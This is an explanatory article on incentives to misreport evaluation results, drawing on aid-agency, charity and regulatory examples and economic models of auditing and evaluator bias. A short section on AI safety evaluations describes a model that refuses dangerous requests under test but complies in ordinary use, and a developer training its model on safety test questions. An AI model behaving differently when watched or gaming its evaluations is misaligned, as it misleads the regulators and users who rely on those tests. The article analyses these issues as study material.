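# Incentives to misreport evaluation results to funders, regulators and auditors

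## What counts as misreporting an evaluation?

Someone misreports an evaluation when they present the result to a funder or regulator as more favourable than it is, and either know this or avoid finding out. Charities, aid agencies and companies often receive money or permission based on evidence they produce themselves or pay someone else to produce. Economists analyse the problem with principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party relies on another that knows more. Much of the evidence on misreporting comes from development aid, charities and regulated industry. The same question now arises for AI developers, who test their own models for dangers and publish the results.

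In an invented example, a charity runs ten clinics in a rural district. A foundation gives it $500,000 a year and renews the grant each spring if the charity's yearly report shows that at least 6,000 children completed their vaccinations. The foundation is the principal, the party that gives money, permission or trust and wants to know the true result. The charity is the agent, which does the work and knows more about the result than the foundation does. Nurses count the children every month and send the totals to head office. This regular collection of figures, usually by the agent, is called monitoring. Before the report goes out, a consultant visits the clinics, compares the registers with what parents remember and judges whether the programme works. She is the evaluator, a person or body other than the agent's own project staff who judges the result. An auditor is an evaluator who checks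 claims against a standard, such as accounting rules.

Development agencies have agreed on definitions for some of the relevant terms. The *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), published jointly by the OECD and the Islamic Development Bank, defines evaluation as a systematic and objective assessment of an intervention's design, implementation and results. It defines an external evaluation as one done by people outside the organisations that fund and carry out the work. This definition doesn't specify who chooses or pays the evaluators, so the clinic charity's consultant is external even if the charity hired her. The glossary lists independent evaluation as a separate term.

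Monitoring takes far more money than outside judgement. *What Determines Evaluation Outcomes?* (Michaelowa and Borrmann, 2005), a study of how aid agencies assess their own projects, put the World Bank evaluation department's budget at about $20 million a year. The Bank spent more than $200 million a year on monitoring and evaluation in total, and its operational staff did the regular monitoring of every project. So most of what a principal learns comes from the agent's own figures.

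### Five ways a report can mislead

Suppose that in a bad year only 4,800 children completed their vaccinations.

The charity could write 6,000 anyway. False figures are the crudest form of misreporting, though they can enter long before anyone drafts a report. Campbell (2011), a 1970s paper later reprinted in an evaluation journal, describes American police departments whose superiors judged them by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Some departments left complaints unrecorded, or recorded them only after solving the crime. Outsiders could hardly check, because there was no independent record of the complaints. A vaccination register is easier to check because the foundation can send someone unannounced to ask a sample of families again, which evaluators call a back-check.

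Or the charity could describe the three clinics that beat their targets and leave out the other seven. This is selective reporting, and a back-check of those three clinics would confirm everything the charity reported. Michaelowa and Borrmann describe similar practices, such as glossy brochures about selected projects and agencies' announcements that 80% of their projects have again succeeded. They mention the brochures to illustrate how little unfiltered information voters get, and did not count how many there were.

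A report can also mislead by using a flattering measure, even if every number is true. If the clinics gave more doses than ever but many children missed the last one, a report that counts only doses will show a record year. The choice of starting point matters just as much. Campbell passes on rumours that staff in some remedial-education programmes gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that the gain by the second test would look larger. Other programmes were rumoured to teach only the pupils with the lowest scores. Those pupils would have seemed to improve even without teaching, because people with an extreme score on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next (regression to the mean).

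If the charity picks the consultant, it can look for someone lenient, whose earlier reports were gentle or who lets the clinic managers decide which parents she interviews. It may also be able to set her questions. Rod MacLeod, a consultant at INTRAC, an organisation that works with charities on monitoring and evaluation, notes that someone in a distant head office almost always writes the terms of reference, which set an evaluation's purpose, its main questions and often parts of its method. He objects that local partners have no say in them, but the same control would let an organisation steer an evaluator away from its weak spots. An evaluator who hopes for another contract may not resist. Economists call it collusion when an evaluator and agent cooperate at the principal's expense, even without a spoken agreement. The evaluator in Michaelowa and Borrmann's account accepts the contacts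 and information that the project manager offers because the visit goes more smoothly that way.

The remaining option is not to measure. In the bad year the charity cancels the consultant's visit, or stops following children up after their first dose. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) thought that people who run public programmes normally prefer this. Governments present reforms as if they were certain to work, so evidence of failure is politically dangerous, and most administrators "wisely prefer" evaluations whose outcomes they can control. "There is safety under the cloak of ignorance," he wrote. A missing measurement is misreporting only when the agent avoids it so as not to know and lets the principal go on believing in a good result. A charity that cannot afford a survey and says so in its report is not misreporting.

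### Honest error and gaming

Michaelowa and Borrmann write the result that an evaluation reports as

Ŷ = Y + λ

where Y is the true result and λ is the evaluation bias, the gap between the two. If the clinics vaccinated 4,800 children and the evaluation reports 6,000, λ is 1,200. The usual principal-agent models treat λ as an error that comes from outside and that nobody controls. Michaelowa and Borrmann let the evaluator choose it. Both kinds of gap exist, and the equation looks the same for each.

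A crackdown on speeding in Connecticut shows how large an honest error can be. Traffic deaths in the state reached a record 324 in 1955, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff responded with unusually severe enforcement. When deaths fell to 284 the next year, Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved 40 lives, a fall of 12.3%, and was definitely worthwhile. Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross put the two figures into a series that ran from 1951 to 1959. The count had risen and fallen before the crackdown, and the 1956 fall was only slightly larger than those in three other years. The crackdown also followed a record year, when a governor is most likely to act and the next year's count is most likely to be lower anyway. Campbell still concluded that the crackdown did some good, since deaths did not rise in any later year of the series, but the governor's comparison could not show that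 it had saved 40 lives.

Campbell thought Ribicoff was an honest man who had read his numbers too hopefully. If the governor had seen the longer series and picked the two years that suited him, he would have been choosing a flattering measure, but his announcement would have read the same. The difference is what the reporter knew or deliberately avoided finding out, which a report seldom reveals. A researcher who finds that an organisation's figures are higher than independent ones has therefore measured evaluation bias. Calling it misreporting requires further evidence, such as internal documents or errors that repeatedly profit the organisation.

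Gaming differs from both because the measured number really rises, but without progress toward the goal behind it. If the foundation paid per clinic visit, the nurses could spread what they used to do in one appointment over three visits. The visits would be real and the count accurate, but no child would be healthier. Campbell reports that staff at an employment office gave quick interviews that led to little when managers rated them by the number of cases they handled. When managers rated them by the number of people placed in jobs, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a tactic known as creaming.

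Gaming can become misreporting, as it did in Texarkana. Schools there hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions from the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and in a narrow sense they had achieved it, but most observers thought the coaching was a scandal. The scores were real, but they weren't evidence that the children had learned more, and a contractor who kept quiet about the coaching was relying on people to believe they were. When Campbell wrote, people still disagreed about whether it was acceptable to coach pupils with similar questions from other tests.

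Two well-known laws describe parts of this problem. One is Campbell's law, which comes from the paper with the police and school examples. It predicts that the more heavily people rely on a number for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the number will be, and the more the number will distort the activity it was supposed to track. The first prediction is about false figures and the second is about gaming, and both can come true at once. Campbell cites the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's work on burglars who earned lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which improved the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of them had not committed the crimes they confessed to, so the statistic was wrong and the sentencing was unjust.

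Campbell also compared votes with census counts in Chicago. People trusted the census more, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. He thought they were right to, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided very little. He claimed the law "at least" for the United States and thought the problem might be universal, but he described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, so the law is best read as a warning about where to look for misreporting.

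Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. According to the version in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999), a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele adds that the regularity may have been genuine, but it depended on the institutions of the time, which a new policy changes. In the clinics, visits and child health may have risen together as long as nobody paid for visits. Goodhart's law therefore describes gaming, and it holds even if everybody tells the truth. Neither law covers honest error, or a result that an organisation decides not to measure, since there is then no number to corrupt.

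### Three funding relationships

How tempting it is to misreport depends a good deal on who pays whom.

Under results-based payment, the principal pays the agent more for a better reported result. Texarkana is a pure case, because every pupil's gain had a price. Many grants tie money to results more loosely. According to MacLeod, UK Aid wants a target in absolute numbers for each year of a project, and the next round of funding may depend on how the evaluation turns out. In both cases the agent benefits from a better figure, and whether it gains by overstating that figure depends on the chance of a check and the penalty that follows.

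The agent may also choose and pay its own evaluator, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. The clinic charity does this when it hires the consultant. A public aid agency does it when it commissions a review of its own projects that the politicians who set its budget will read.

Some principals must impress someone higher up. The officer at the clinic foundation who chose the charity wants to show the foundation's board a success. In government aid the chain is much longer. Michaelowa and Borrmann trace it from voters through politicians, a ministry, an aid agency, consultants or charities, and local staff to a partner institution, and finally to the recipients. Money and instructions travel down the chain and reports travel up, and everyone who passes on a report has their own interest in its contents. The voters who pay for the aid never meet the recipients, who cannot vote in the donor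 country. Every principal below the voters is also someone else's agent. Such a principal can best control the people it pays if evaluations are candid, but favorable evaluations help it with its own superiors.

MacLeod calls the outcome a "dance of deceit" in which charities make claims that are often questionable, and donors pretend to believe them and report them upwards. The civil servants who hand out the grants answer to national auditors and parliamentary committees, who want proof that the money worked. MacLeod is judging from long experience in the field and gives no figures on how common this is. On his account, the principal can have a reason to hide the truth, as well as the agent. All three relationships can hold at once, as they would for the clinics if the foundation paid per child, the charity hired the consultant and the foundation's officer had a board to please.

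### Safety evaluations of AI models

Companies that build AI models also judge their own work for others. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its safeguards work. Some developers have set safety thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back. They publish results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The developer is the agent here, and its principals include investors and regulators. A reassuring result can help the developer avoid delay and expense.

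Unlike in the clinics, a model may refuse a dangerous request during a test and comply with a similar one in ordinary use, because something in the wording or setting of the test changes its output. The test then makes the model look safer than it is, but that alone does not mean the developer misreported the result. The model is what the OECD/IsDB glossary calls the evaluand, the thing under evaluation, and the developer is the one that reports on it. A developer that publishes such a result in good faith has made an honest error. If its staff saw signs that the model behaved differently under test and left them out of the system card, that is selective reporting. If they suspected a difference and chose not to check, they avoided measuring. A developer that trained its model on the questions in a safety test would be doing what the contractors did in Texarkana.

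## When does it pay to overstate a result?

Suppose the foundation in the clinic example stops renewing a yearly grant and pays the charity $20 for each vaccinated child instead. Gavi, an international vaccine fund, once paid governments the same amount for each extra child who received a routine vaccine, according to Clist (2016), in *Payment By Results In Development Aid*. Every child the charity invents now brings in another $20. Call this gain b. The foundation sometimes recounts, and with probability q it finds the false entry. The charity then loses the $20 and pays a further penalty, f, for that child. Overstating pays when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

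(1 − q)b > qf

If b is $20 and q is 10%, the left side is $18, so f must exceed $180 for lying to lose money on average. With a 50% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed only $20, and with a 1% chance, $1,980. A foundation that only takes back the money it paid for invented children has set f at zero, so overstating pays unless discovery is certain.

A check doesn't always uncover an overstatement, so the chance of detection, q, is usually lower than the chance of a check. If the foundation recounts one report in ten and a recount finds only half of all overstatements, q is 5% and f must exceed $380. In the bad year, when the charity vaccinated 4,800 children, reporting 6,000 would earn it an extra $24,000. To deter this, the foundation would need to threaten a penalty of more than $216,000 if its recounts always worked, or $456,000 if they missed half the false entries. If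 the evaluator hoped for more work from the charity, q might be lower still.

### Checks that cost money

The foundation can choose how often to check, but checks are expensive. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out when a contract should require one. In his model, a person who owes money has an uncertain income that nobody else can see, and so is tempted to understate it and pay less. A check uses up resources but reveals the income without error. Townsend proved that, under his assumptions, the best contract sets a fixed payment and requires a check only when income is too low to cover it. Ordinary debt works this way, since lenders don't inspect a firm's books unless it defaults.

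When payment depends on reported results, agents are tempted to overstate them, so the high reports are the ones to check. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal who can check only a few of the agents asking for money, when every agent wants as much as possible. The best scheme puts everyone who reports above a cutoff into a pool and checks some of them at random.

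Townsend's main proof covers only contracts in which a given report always leads to a check or never does. He then gave an example in which random checks do better. If a liar who is caught loses everything, the principal can save money by checking a little less often without making lying attractive. He acknowledged that this limited the force of his main result. In the clinic formula, the charity stays honest as long as q is greater than b/(b + f), so a larger penalty allows rarer checks.

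Ten years later the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that random checks are best in much more general circumstances, including taxation and insurance. They assumed that the principal could commit to a plan of checks in advance. They also found that the principal should reward people whose reports turn out to be true. Suppose deterring the false report of 6,000 requires a penalty of $216,000, but the foundation can take at most $100,000 from the charity. A bonus of just over $116,000 for any report that passed a recount would make up the difference. With a 10% chance of a recount, the bonus would cost the foundation an average of about $11,600 a year.

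Few governments would adopt such a scheme. Kim Border, who studied random tax audits with Joel Sobel, told Caltech's magazine that it might be unfair to give rebates to honest taxpayers who were audited and nothing to those who weren't. He also doubted that American lawmakers would agree to pay people for doing their duty.

The principal may not keep its own promise to check, either. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) explains that once a contract has persuaded agents to report truthfully, a costly audit is no longer in the principal's interest. But if agents expect the principal to skip the audit, they lose their reason to be honest. A random plan is especially hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily tell whether the principal followed it. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a long relationship in which the principal cannot commit to a plan. The best inspections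 then follow a predictable cycle, which the principal suspends while the agent admits to a violation and pays fines. *Costly state verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2024) finds that predictable inspections can be best even for a principal who can commit, in cases where no money changes hands and the principal is more afraid of ruin than the agent.

### Penalties that nobody can impose

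A charity cannot pay $216,000 if it has already spent the money on nurses. If the most it could lose were $60,000, the foundation would have to discover the truth more than 28% of the time to deter it from falsely reporting 6,000, almost three times as often as before.

Large penalties also fall on honest organisations when checks are wrong, a possibility that Townsend's model rules out. Suppose the clinics really did vaccinate 6,000 children, but some parents forgot and the recount found 5,800. At $180 a child, the charity would owe $36,000 even though its report was true. Honest charities might turn down money on those terms. Risk puts organisations off even without heavy fines. Clist reports that several stopped bidding for work under the Girls' Education Challenge, a British aid fund, once they understood what payment by results would involve, partly because they would have to finance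 the work themselves until the payments arrived.

Even when the agent could bear the penalty, the principal may not want to impose it. If the foundation closes the clinics, children go without vaccines. Clist points out that aid donors have a poor record of enforcing conditions. He cites the economist Jakob Svensson, who argued that donors' concern about inequality undermined their attempts to withhold aid. Donors also often have few ways to move unspent money elsewhere. A donor may refuse to pay under one contract and then send the recipient the money in another form. If the charity believes that the foundation will punish only one in five of the false reports it finds, the penalty has to be five times as large, or $900 a child instead of $180. The foundation could be even more reluctant to impose a penalty that large.

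Economists usually recommend the largest possible penalty, since a penalty that keeps everyone honest never has to be imposed. According to *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment* (2015), a preliminary paper, this advice fails when the principal cannot commit to auditing. Moderate penalties can then work better because they help give the principal a reason to audit.

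### Reports that just pass

Under the original grant, the charity kept its funding if it vaccinated at least 6,000 children. Say that renewal is worth $50,000 to the charity after the cost of running the clinics, that false entries have a 10% chance of being discovered, and that the penalty is $900 for each invented child. A charity that lies expects to gain $45,000 and to lose $90 for each child it invents. Lying therefore pays if the charity is fewer than 500 children short of the target.

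A charity that reached 5,900 children would report 6,000. One that reached 4,800 would report the true number, and one that reached 6,100 would have no reason to lie. No charity would invent more children than it needed to reach 6,000, since each one adds to the expected penalty and brings in no more money. If the foundation funded hundreds of such charities, very few would report just below 6,000, and many would report 6,000 or slightly more. When the foundation pays $20 for each child, a penalty of $900 a child is far more than it needs to deter false reports. But for a charity with 5,999 vaccinations, a single false entry secures the whole grant, and only a penalty above $450,000 would deter it.

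The example assumes that the penalty grows with the size of the lie. If the charity would lose the same amount for inventing one child or 1,200, and the foundation was equally likely to find out, a charity far below the target would be as tempted to lie as one that had nearly reached it, and both would still report 6,000. A cluster of reports at 6,000 doesn't by itself prove that anyone lied, because nurses who know they are 50 children short may spend December looking for 50 more. Where passing means staying below a limit, as with pollution or an AI developer's safety threshold, false reports should cluster just under it.

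### Rewards for what can be measured

If large penalties are unrealistic, the foundation can offer a smaller reward. At $5 a child and a 10% chance of discovery, any penalty above $45 would make lying unprofitable. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave another reason for weak rewards, which applies even if every report is true.

In the multitask model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks, and the principal can measure only some of them. Paying more for the measured tasks makes the agent work harder on them and, if the tasks compete for the same hours, less on the others. A nurse paid for each vaccination has less reason to spend twenty minutes with a mother who is worried about her baby's weight. When the neglected work matters enough, the principal does better with a weak reward or a fixed salary, as long as the agent would do a reasonable amount of work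 without a bonus. *Strategic Interaction and Donor Policy Determination in a Domestic Setting* (Murshed, 2002) applies the idea to aid agencies and notes that it depends on the tasks competing for effort. If doing one task well makes the other easier, strong rewards are less harmful.

To illustrate the problem, Clist describes a donor who wants better-educated workers and pays a government for each child who finishes school. The government can raise completion by improving its teaching, which is slow and expensive, or by pressing children not to drop out. Pressing them to stay may be much cheaper, but it can even reduce learning if disruptive pupils remain in class. Completion would then be a poor guide to learning, as Goodhart's law predicts.

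A randomised trial in China, which Clist also describes, found a side effect of this kind. Researchers paid some schools for reducing anaemia among their pupils and gave others information and a fixed grant. Anaemia fell in both groups, but healthy pupils in the schools with the incentive had lower test scores. The researchers suspected that school meals had taken time from teaching.

Under the multitask model, some reward for measured results can still be worthwhile. Clist cites the economist Derek Neal, who argued that this is true if neither kind of effort harms the measured result or the true goal. The donor's school payments would not meet this condition if keeping disruptive pupils in class made the others learn less.

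### How better evaluation can make aid worse

Better measurement should help, because a funder can safely pay more for a result it can measure well. Anders Olofsgård, an economist who studies aid, describes an exception in VoxEU's *Why political short-sightedness and randomised control trials can be a deadly mix*. In his model, a government pays an aid agency according to its results. The agency can improve its results by replacing weak projects with better ones, though its staff and contractors resist this. It can also move people and money from slow work, such as helping local institutions learn to run programmes themselves, to activities with quick, visible results.

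At first the government measures results poorly, so tying the agency's pay closely to them would make much of that pay depend on luck. The agency dislikes that risk, so the government ties only a little of its pay to results. Later the government starts using randomised trials, which assign people to a programme by lot and compare them with those left out. The trials measure short-term results more accurately, so the government can tie more of the agency's pay to results.

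Let β be the strength of the reward, from 0 for none to 1 for the full value of the result. Let c₁ be the cost of improving projects and c₂ the cost of moving resources away from slow work. Compared with no reward, the agency's total contribution to development then changes by

β/c₁ − β²/(2c₂²)

The first term is the benefit of better projects, and the second is the damage from neglecting slow work. The damage grows with the square of β, so it eventually equals the benefit. Suppose c₁ = 2, c₂ = 1, and an impatient government, which cares only about quick results, sets β at 0.5 when measurement is poor. Development improves by 0.125. With perfect measurement, the same government would set β at 1, and the improvement would fall to zero. Under a patient government, which rewards the agency for its whole contribution, the same change in measurement would raise the improvement from 0.125 to 0.5.

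The exception requires c₂² to be smaller than c₁, so moving resources has to be easy compared with improving projects. Olofsgård's model is theoretical, so it shows that better tools can do harm but not how often they do. The model also gives the patient government an advantage by assuming that it can observe and reward the agency's whole contribution, which real governments struggle to measure.

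Nobody in the model lies, but a stronger reward also increases the gain from a false report. Trials could offset this if outsiders ran them and made false reports easier to detect. If the agency ran its own trials, it would have more to gain from overstating their results.

### Reputation and honesty

Many people who run charities would object that they don't calculate like this. They care about their reputation, and they think lying is wrong.

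The formula already includes part of the value of a reputation, because f includes the future grants a charity might lose from other funders if it were caught reporting made-up children. This loss matters more to a charity that cares more about the future, and a charity that may close next month has much less to lose. In Murshed's model of an aid agency, staff receive a fixed wage now and expect their performance to affect their later pay. They put in the best amount of effort only if they value future pay as highly as present pay.

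Reputation raises b as well as f, because it makes a good result more valuable. Murshed assumes that others can verify how well the staff performed, but when funders see only a report, a false success can impress them as much as a real one until somebody checks. Clist notes that donors may treat the result they pay for as a sign of how well a country or charity is doing overall, so a good figure can bring in far more than the $20 in the contract.

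To account for honesty, let h be the amount a person would give up to avoid lying. Overstating then pays only when (1 − q)b is greater than qf + h. With a $20 gain (b), a 10% chance of discovery (q) and an $80 penalty (f), a lie has an expected profit of $10 before subtracting h. Anyone whose h is more than $10 will tell the truth, and some people would refuse to lie at any price. The formula therefore predicts where the pressure to lie is greatest, but not that everyone under that pressure will give in.

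Tax records show that honesty often isn't enough to keep reports accurate when they are hard to check. In *Audits or Distortions*, Zilberman writes that self-employed people in the United States, who mostly report their own income, report considerably less than they earn. Charity workers may be more scrupulous about vaccination figures than taxpayers are about their income. But strong rewards can change who applies for the work. Clist cites a field experiment in Indonesia that supported the common idea that higher pay attracts people who care less about the job's purpose.

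Penalties may also weaken honesty. When day-care centres in Israel introduced small fines for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Parents seem to have felt that lateness was unfair to the staff until the fine let them pay for the extra time. In a laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, people did less for a principal who set a minimum level of performance than for one who trusted them to choose. Clist, who describes both studies, warns that most such evidence concerns individuals rather than organisations. Neither study was about lying, but if a small penalty affects honesty in the same way, it could lower h by more than it adds to the expected loss.

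A funder that wants to rely more on reputation can avoid tying money to any single number. Clist draws here on work by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston on contracts that deliberately leave some terms vague. The foundation could tell the charity that good work will lead to future grants without saying which figures it will use to judge that work. The charity would then have little reason to inflate any particular figure. This works only if the foundation awards grants regularly and is good at telling which charities deserve them.

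## Why would an evaluator or a funder accept a flattering result?

So far, the foundation has wanted the truth and has struggled mainly with the cost of finding it. But the officer who chose the clinic charity has a board to please, and the consultant who visits the clinics would like more work. If both gain from good news, more visits may do little to correct the charity's figures.

Michaelowa and Borrmann modeled this problem in a 2005 study of aid agencies and published a journal version, *Evaluation Bias and Incentive Structures in Bi- and Multilateral Aid Agencies*, in 2006. The model has four main actors: politicians in a donor country, the aid agency they fund, an evaluator who works for the agency, and the manager of a project abroad. Voters also matter because the politicians want their support.

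### Why an aid agency gains from some bias

The project manager decides how hard to work and how good a result to report. An evaluator visits with probability q. In slightly simplified notation, the manager tries to make this sum as large as possible:

q[Π(Ŷ) − T(R − Ŷ)] + (1 − q)Π(R) + S

R is the result the manager reports, and Ŷ is the result the evaluator reports. Π is what the manager gains from a good result, such as a better reputation or a longer contract. T is his penalty for claiming more than the evaluator did, which may be only that the agency stops offering him interesting posts. S is the comfort of an easy job, and it shrinks as he works harder. If nobody ever visits, he does no work and claims as much as he can.

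The manager's penalty depends on how far his report is from the evaluator's, not on how far it is from the truth. Suppose a project deserves 5 out of 10 and the evaluator gives it 7. The manager can also claim 7 without penalty, even if he was certain that she would evaluate the project. He also works less, because he has less reason to improve a project that the evaluator will praise anyway.

An agency that cared only about good projects would therefore insist on accurate evaluations. In the model, however, the agency cares about the size of its budget. Politicians set that budget, and they gain votes when voters hear that aid works but lose votes when they raise taxes to pay for it. What each project contributes to the agency's case for more money is

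Y + λ − g(λ)

where Y is the true result and λ is the evaluation bias, as before. The new term, g, stands for the risk that a newspaper or a campaigning charity will discover the gap. A bias of 2 adds 2 points to the reported result and subtracts g(2). It also lowers Y somewhat, because the manager works less.

Michaelowa and Borrmann assume that g rises faster than the bias does. Few people would notice if an agency called an adequate road a good one, but a collapsed bridge in a list of successes could become a scandal. A small exaggeration therefore helps the agency more than it harms it, and the agency gains from exaggerating further until the added harm equals the added benefit. This result depends on the assumed shape of g, which nobody measured. If even a slight exaggeration were likely to come out and do serious damage, the agency would prefer not to exaggerate at all.

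How much an agency fears exposure depends on who monitors it. International charities follow the World Bank closely, partly because many national agencies later adopt its policies. The charities pass what they find to the media. National agencies get less of this attention, but voters in their own countries can hold them responsible more easily. Michaelowa and Borrmann could not say from theory alone which effect is stronger.

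Funders have other reasons to overlook a poor result. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Martens, Mummert and colleagues, 2001) describes research by David Dollar and Jakob Svensson on World Bank loans that required governments to reform their economies. About a third of the loans missed their policy targets, but the Bank paid out most of those anyway. It wanted the borrowers to be able to repay its earlier loans, and other creditors were pressing it to pay. In *International donor agencies' incentive structures and foreign aid effectiveness*, Monkam (2012) examines how incentives inside agencies can create pressure to spend money, which she calls the "Money-Moving Syndrome". A bad evaluation is awkward for staff who need to make the next payment.

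An evaluator can also give a good rating as a favour to the recipient. *Strategic Evaluations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2025) studies whether the World Bank used favourable ratings to keep the loyalty of countries that had helped found a rival bank led by China.

### How the evaluator chooses

The agency does not write the evaluation. It can, however, let a consultant know what it hopes to read and mention that there may be another contract. The evaluator then weighs three things:

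U = (1 − θ)A(λ) + θQ(λ) + Z(λ)

A(λ) is the agency's approval of her report. It rises with bias at first and then falls, because the agency also fears exposure. Q(λ) is the quality of the report, which falls as bias grows. Quality earns her a reputation with other clients. Z(λ) is how pleasant the work is, and it rises with bias. The weight θ (theta) runs from 0 to 1 and measures her independence from the agency. At 0 she has no other possible client, so her wider reputation is worth nothing. At 1 she has so many alternatives that she can ignore what the agency thinks.

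In the model, Z represents collusion between the evaluator and the project manager. He can arrange her interviews, select the documents, accompany her on field trips and have an answer ready for every question. He may also take her to dinner or show her the sights. His help is valuable when she has a small budget and only a few days, but if she accepts it, she sees mostly what he has chosen to show her.

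To see how the terms combine, take some invented functions and measure bias in points on a ten-point scale. Let A = 4λ − λ², Q = −λ² and Z = λ. The evaluator's utility is then

U = (1 − θ)(4λ − λ²) − θλ² + λ = (5 − 4θ)λ − λ²

It is highest where its slope, 5 − 4θ − 2λ, equals zero, so she chooses

λ = (5 − 4θ)/2

A fully independent evaluator (θ = 1) chooses a bias of 0.5, and a fully dependent one (θ = 0) chooses 2.5. If the project deserves 5 out of 10, the independent evaluator reports 5.5 and the dependent one reports 7.5. An evaluator halfway between them reports 6.5.

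The agency's approval is highest at a bias of 2, so the fully dependent evaluator flatters the project more than the agency would like. The extra half point comes from the manager's help. Without Z, she would choose a bias of 2 − 2θ, which is 2 if she is fully dependent and 0 if fully independent. The sizes come from invented numbers, but the two sources of bias are separate in any version of the model. An evaluator with more clients would still rely on the manager, and sending her after he has left would not reduce her need for the agency's next contract.

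The evaluator's bias also depends on how important the project is to the office that commissions the evaluation. A ministry with several hundred projects can easily survive one bad report, so its approval depends less on any single result. If this makes A a tenth as large, the halfway evaluator chooses a bias of about 1.1 instead of 1.5. The approval of a manager who commissions a review of his only project depends more on the result.

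### Insiders and outsiders

An external evaluator can depend on an organisation more than its own employees do. Germany's development ministry hired external consultants for its evaluations, but they usually wrote their reports in German, which kept foreign competitors out and left the consultants reliant on a handful of German agencies. Michaelowa and Borrmann cite earlier German work in which agencies recruiting evaluators gave more weight to personal contacts and "harmonic relations" than to expertise. A firm that earned most of its income from testing one AI developer's models would also have a low θ.

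The head of the World Bank's evaluation department was an insider with unusual protection. He reported to the board, which represents the Bank's member countries, and not to its president. His fixed term was renewable only once, and he could not take another job at the Bank afterwards, so he had good reason to care about his reputation elsewhere. His staff could take other jobs at the Bank, and some of them might one day want to work in the departments they were judging. According to *What influences World Bank project evaluations?* (Kilby and Michaelowa, 2016), the board took over appointing the department's head from the president in 1975, under pressure from the US Congress.

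KfW, a German development bank, also relied mostly on its own staff for evaluations, but they came from departments other than the one responsible for the project. They often arrived several years after the project had ended, when its manager had moved on and could do little to help or steer them. Aid to developing countries was only about 3% of KfW's business, so the bank had less to lose from a bad result.

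GTZ, the German agency for technical aid, reviewed projects while they were still running. The project manager was there to guide the reviewer, and the result could decide whether the project continued. From 2000 the manager also chose the reviewer. Managers tended to pick a colleague who ran another project and might later choose them in return. GTZ had long argued that its evaluations were mainly for learning and that the ministry could handle control. Michaelowa and Borrmann doubted that staff could learn much from reviews that merely praised their work.

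### Success rates at the German agencies

Michaelowa and Borrmann compared the share of projects that evaluators at each organisation called successful, including those that were successful only with reservations.

| Year | GTZ | KfW | World Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 74% | 64% | 69% |
| 1995 | 88% | 72% | 63% |
| 1996 | 89% | 85% | 70% |
| 1997 | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| 1998–99 | 87% | 66% | 76% |
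| 2000 | 97% | 73% | 73% |

GTZ's rate rose by 10 percentage points in the year that managers began to choose their reviewers. (Another table in the paper gives 96% for 2000.) The timing fits the model, but the rate had also risen by 14 points between 1994 and 1995, and Michaelowa and Borrmann describe no new rule that could explain that earlier rise. GTZ gave them only summary figures, so they could not calculate how much of either rise might be due to chance.

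The ministry commissioned its own reviews of both agencies' projects, and these offer a partial check on the agencies' own ratings. Between 1990 and 1996, the ministry's evaluators judged 67% of GTZ projects successful, while GTZ judged 87% successful in its own reviews from 1994 to 2000. The gap was much smaller for KfW, with 71% successful according to the ministry and 74% according to KfW. If GTZ's projects really had been better than KfW's, the ministry's evaluators should have rated them higher, but they rated KfW's slightly higher.

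The 20-point gap still doesn't measure GTZ's bias, because the ministry and GTZ looked at different projects, mostly in different years, and used their own rating systems. In 1994, the first year in GTZ's figures, its success rate was only 7 points above the ministry's average. GTZ's reviews also came earlier than the others', its managers had more control over them, and it published only summaries of the results. Michaelowa and Borrmann acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of these differences. Their figures are better evidence that agencies' success rates aren't comparable than that choosing its own reviewer raises an agency's rate by any particular amount.

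One of their results doesn't fit the model. GTZ managers also wrote a final report on each project, and in 2000 they called only 82% of projects successful, well below the reviewers' figure. A manager should be at least as generous to his own project as a colleague is. Michaelowa and Borrmann suggest timing explains this. Many managers had contracts that lasted only as long as the project, so a bad review halfway through could cost them their jobs. By the time they wrote the final report, they had either found other work or knew the project could no longer employ them. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the figures and did not test it.

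They also looked for signs of collusion in what evaluators blamed for poor results, since an evaluator who wants to spare the manager can blame the economy. The ministry's evaluators rated project implementation at least satisfactory in 72% of cases, but external conditions, such as the local economy, in only 61%. At the World Bank, where evaluators came after the project had ended, the overall ratings of the Bank and of the borrowing governments were almost the same. On narrower questions, however, evaluators were satisfied with the Bank's supervision in 75% of cases and with the borrower's implementation in 66%. This pattern is weak evidence of collusion, because governments and economies may simply have performed worse than the project staff.

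An agency can also influence its success rate by choosing how to measure success. Evaluators expected the benefits to last in only 55% of the ministry's projects and 53% of the World Bank's. If success had required both a satisfactory outcome and lasting benefits, fewer than half of either organisation's projects would have passed. Michaelowa and Borrmann suspect that agencies settle on the rate that suits them. KfW and the World Bank deal with private firms, which would hardly believe a figure close to 100%.

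### The World Bank's ratings of itself

When a World Bank project ends, the staff who supervised it write a report and rate the outcome. The Bank's evaluation department, now called the Independent Evaluation Group, checks these ratings against the documents. It also assesses some projects more fully, usually with a visit to the country. In the group's database, *World Bank Project Ratings*, the rating from the fuller assessment replaces the one from the document check.

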